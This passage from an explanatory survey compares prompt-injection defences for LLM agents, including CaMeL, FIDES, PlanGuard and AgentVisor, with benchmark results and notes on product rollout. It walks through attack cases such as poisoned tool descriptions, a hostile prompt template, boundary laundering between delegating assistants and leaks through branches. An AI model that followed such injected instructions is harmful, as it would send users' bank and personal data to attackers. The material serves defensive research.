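Tags can also miss information that a program reveals indirectly. Suppose a program requests the forecast for Boston if the user's balance is below £100, and for New York otherwise. The city's name doesn't come from the bank data, but the weather company could learn something about the balance from it. Dongol shows that tags that follow data but ignore such branches aren't enough for every plan. Dongol didn't model CaMeL's strict mode, which is designed to cover branches. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example that CaMeL misses because the program skips the branch in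 question. Tallam and Miller add that the number of times a program repeats a call can reveal a secret number. An attacker who controls only the forecast can't create such leaks, because the planner must already have written the branch or loop.

### When the planner reads the attacker's text

CaMeL's protection depends on the planner reading only trusted text. CaMeLoT, which adopts CaMeL's threat model, treats the user's prompt, the system prompt and the output of some tools as trusted. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee as a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. It counts tool descriptions as trusted, so a poisoned tool definition is outside the threat model.

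Suppose the weather tool's description contains a false rule that every forecast requires the user's bank balance in a "budget" field. The planner may follow the rule and write a program that reads the balance and passes it to the weather tool. The interpreter would let the program read the balance but deny the weather call, because the balance keeps the same tag regardless of how the call got into the plan.

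A false rule that all email has to go through a relay address is harder to stop, because the planner would write the attacker's address into the program as the recipient. CaMeLoT trusts text that the planner writes directly into the program, so a security rule that checks only where an address came from would accept it. A security rule that compares the recipient with the people allowed to read the attached payslip would stop the email. Harmful actions that reveal nothing private, such as deleting a file, need separate rules.

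CaMeL may also require longer tool definitions. Its planner writes code to handle tool outputs it never sees, so it can't work out their format by looking at them, as an ordinary assistant can. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of the output format to every tool in their two benchmarks. If an outside server supplies these descriptions, the planner reads more untrusted text, and the client has more to review and pin.

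A hostile prompt template makes the attack even easier, because the template arrives as part of the user's message, which CaMeL trusts. Given Croce and South's template, the planner would probably write a program that fetches the forecast, reads the balance and calls send_research_data. The first two calls would run. A rule that the weather company can't read bank data would stop the third, but only if it covered send_research_data, a tool the user may not know exists. A sensible default would be to deny private data to any tool that has no rule.

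Tallam and Miller propose scanning the user's first prompt for suspicious links and phrases. This scan might well let through a template that reads like an ordinary offer of weather advice.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found a similar weakness in systems where one assistant delegates work to others, because each assistant treats the request it receives as its user's instruction. In their demonstration, one assistant fetched information about job applicants from a database, and another received a request to send a summary to a colleague. The database also contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outsider. The request included this instruction as part of the summary, so the next planner treated it as trusted text and added the email to its plan. All the assistants used CaMeL, and each followed its own plan correctly.

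The researchers call this boundary laundering. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between assistants separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

### AgentDojo and CaMeL's results

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built to measure both security and usefulness. Its four simulated settings contain 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, and a separate set of attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account.

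AgentDojo pairs each task with every attacker goal in the same setting. It hides the attacker's instruction in data that a tool will return, then lets the assistant work on the task. Ordinary code then checks the simulated inbox or bank account to determine whether the assistant completed the task and whether the attacker succeeded. AgentDojo doesn't use a language model as the judge because an injection might work on that model too. The original version had 629 pairs, and more attacker goals for the office setting have since raised the total to 949.

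All these attacks arrive in tool outputs. AgentDojo therefore tests CaMeL against the false error but not against the poisoned definition or the template.

The CaMeL paper, in a passage that Willison quotes, says the system "effectively solves" AgentDojo. According to an early figure that Tallam and Miller cite, it completed 67 percent of the tasks. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues published results with newer models. They divided the tools in each setting among several assistants and gave each one CaMeL. They also switched off the data-flow rules, so the results measure only the separation of the plan from untrusted text. The table shows how often the 949 attacks succeeded.

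| Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

Every attack that got past CaMeL relied on boundary laundering, and none succeeded against multi-CaMeL.

CaMeL greatly reduced successful attacks on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but few attacks succeeded against the newest models even without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might still succeed against GPT-5.5. The case for using CaMeL with such a model is that the plan stays fixed even if an attacker finds wording that would fool the model.

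### Costs of a fixed plan

Assistants complete fewer tasks with CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested it on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, in which one assistant delegates professional work to four specialised ones. Across five models, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The reduction was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so it may keep shrinking as models get better at planning.

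*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that the two-model design has no solution for tasks whose required actions appear only in untrusted data. For example, if a user asks the assistant to do whatever the landlord's latest email requests, even a better planner can't write the steps without reading the email.

The planner can include steps that depend on a forecast if the user describes them in advance. For example, it turns "If it's going to snow, pay Sam to clear the drive" into a branch in the program. A false forecast could still trigger the payment, but it couldn't change who was paid, because Sam's name came from the user. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a breach of CaMeL's guarantee, since the payment was already in the plan.

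Someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date, which the CaMeL paper lists among its limitations. Willison welcomed CaMeL as the first credible defence he had seen that didn't simply add more AI, but he was nervous about any system that requires users to think about security policies. Tallam and Miller expect companies with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules.

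CaMeL also checks its rules against only one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a company that requires an assistant to resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. CaMeL has no natural way to express this requirement. It also may not detect a forbidden call until the last line of the program, after spending time and money on the rest. CaMeLoT checks the whole program before running it and, if it finds a violation, describes the problem to the planner so that the planner can write a better program.

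Using two models also takes more computation. Tallam and Miller estimate that it doubles the number of model calls, and that reading ten emails could take more than ten seconds at GPT-4's speed. The reader's task is easier than the planner's, so a smaller, cheaper model can do it, which avoids some of the extra computation. Willison adds that the reader could run on the user's own computer, so the company providing the planner would never see the user's emails or bank records.

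### FIDES and the choice of one step at a time

Microsoft's FIDES also tracks where data came from and who may read it, but it doesn't require a complete plan in advance (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). The main model chooses one call at a time, as in an ordinary assistant. When a tool returns untrusted text, the system stores it and gives the model only a name for it.

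If the next step depends on the text, the model can have an isolated reader answer a narrow question about it. For example, the reader might be allowed to answer only yes or no when asked whether an email requests a meeting. The model can then decide, without reading the email, whether to open the calendar. It can also read the stored text in full, but the system then treats the whole conversation as untrusted and blocks tool calls that require a trusted conversation.

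Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary assistant, 21 succeeded when FIDES hid untrusted text but didn't enforce its rules, and none succeeded when it did both. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes in the last case, but the researchers examined and rejected them. Without attacks, the ordinary assistant completed an average of 84 percent of tasks across the four settings, while FIDES with its rules completed 50 percent. In the travel setting, replacing GPT-4o with o1, a stronger reasoning model from the same year, raised FIDES's completion rate from 41 to 68 percent.

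Many of the failures were by design. Several banking tasks ask the assistant to read a file and carry out the instructions in it, the same behavior an injection attack relies on.

FIDES also assumes tool descriptions are trustworthy and treats the user's messages as public. So a poisoned description with instructions to copy the user's current request, like some of ContextLeak's, would not break FIDES's confidentiality rules, even if the user had mentioned a medical condition.

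### Assistants with narrower jobs

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) place CaMeL among six designs that follow one principle: once an assistant has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The researchers doubt that general-purpose assistants can meet this standard with current language models, so they recommend limiting what each assistant can do.

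In their simplest design, the model translates the user's request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the result. A less restrictive design has the model commit to a list of calls before it reads any tool output. If the user asks it to email today's schedule to the boss, a hidden instruction in the calendar can't add a call or change the recipient, but it can change the body of the email. A third design, similar to Jacob and colleagues' assistants, has an isolated model read each document and return only a simple answer about it. The dual LLM pattern and programs like CaMeL's extend these ideas to more complicated tasks.

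The remaining design deals with attacks in the user's own prompt, which most of the others don't prevent. It deletes the prompt from the model's context once the model has turned it into, for example, a database query. In the weather case, deleting the prompt then would be too late, because the model would already have turned the template's steps into calls.

The paper works through ten case studies instead of ranking the designs by a single score. Its recommendations would be easy to apply to an assistant that only gives weather advice, because that assistant doesn't need a bank tool. Without one, even a successful injection couldn't obtain the balance.

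### Checking an ordinary assistant's calls

Two systems from April 2026 let the ordinary assistant read everything, but they check its tool calls with a model that doesn't see the outside text.

*PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) uses a separate planner that receives only the user's request and the tool definitions, and lists the calls the request should need. PlanGuard blocks any call to an unlisted tool. If the tool is listed but the arguments differ, another model checks whether the difference is harmless, such as a date in another format.

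PlanGuard cut the success rate of InjecAgent's 1,054 attacks from 72.8 percent to zero. It raised false alarms in 1.49 percent of harmless cases, but that rose to between 27 and 38 percent when the researchers removed the judging model and required an exact match. The 72.8 percent is artificially high because they had instructed the assistant, which ran DeepSeek-V3.2, to execute any command it found in a tool's output, so that they could measure the defence separately from the model's own resistance to attacks.

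Gong and Deng acknowledge a gap in handling requests such as "pay the bill in the email". The planner can predict a payment but doesn't have the correct amount or payee, so it can't detect whether an attacker has changed them. The planner also reads tool definitions, so a poisoned one might cause it to add the attacker's call to the list.

*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a second model audit each tool call. The auditor receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, the proposed call and a cleaned record of earlier steps, but not the raw tool outputs. It checks whether the tool suits the assistant's role, whether the call serves the user's goal, and whether the arguments match the people and things the user specified. If a call fails the audit, the assistant receives an explanation and revises the call once. AgentVisor then runs the revised call without another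 audit.

Across the tests, AgentVisor reduced the attack success rate to 0.65 percent, while task completion fell by an average of 1.45 percent. The most effective AgentDojo attack on GPT-4o succeeded 45.14 percent of the time without a defence and 0.69 percent with AgentVisor. Harmless tasks took about 1.4 times as long. Under indirect attack, assistants completed 66.67 percent of their tasks when they could revise bad calls, but only 13.33 percent when AgentVisor just blocked them.

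AgentVisor interferes with normal work much less than CaMeL or FIDES does, but it offers no guarantee because a language model makes every decision. It may have an advantage against poisoned tool definitions, because Ying and colleagues don't list these among the auditor's inputs. If a weather tool's description redirected an email, the auditor wouldn't have read the false rule and could detect that the user had named a different recipient. Ying and colleagues didn't test this case, since they put attacks only in users' requests and outside content.

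### Use in products

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, the company's software for building assistants. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes experimental support for FIDES in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant, and in GitHub's official MCP server.

The GitHub server can label material from public repositories as public and untrusted, and material from private ones as private and trusted. An assistant that has read both can't post to a public page without a person's approval. This rule would have interrupted the theft that Invariant Labs demonstrated in May 2025. It is also less restrictive than the company's proposal of one repository per session, because an assistant can still work across several public repositories, or several private ones, without interruption.

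These features would do little for someone who connected an unfamiliar weather server today. Copilot CLI's version enforces rules only for selected tools from the GitHub server. In Agent Framework, developers have to label each source of data, and the system treats the output of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If a developer labelled neither the weather tool nor the bank tool, FIDES would treat a forecast containing malicious instructions as trustworthy and the user's balance as safe to send anywhere. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should make "untrusted" the default.

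Microsoft also plans to propose labels and rules as an addition to MCP, so that servers can send them with their tools and outputs. An honest bank's server could then mark a balance as private, whichever client the customer used. But a hostile server could mislabel its output, as with Google's label for outside material, so clients would have to assign their own labels to servers they don't trust. Microsoft has released a gateway, a program between the client and its servers, which can add labels to output from servers that don't supply them.
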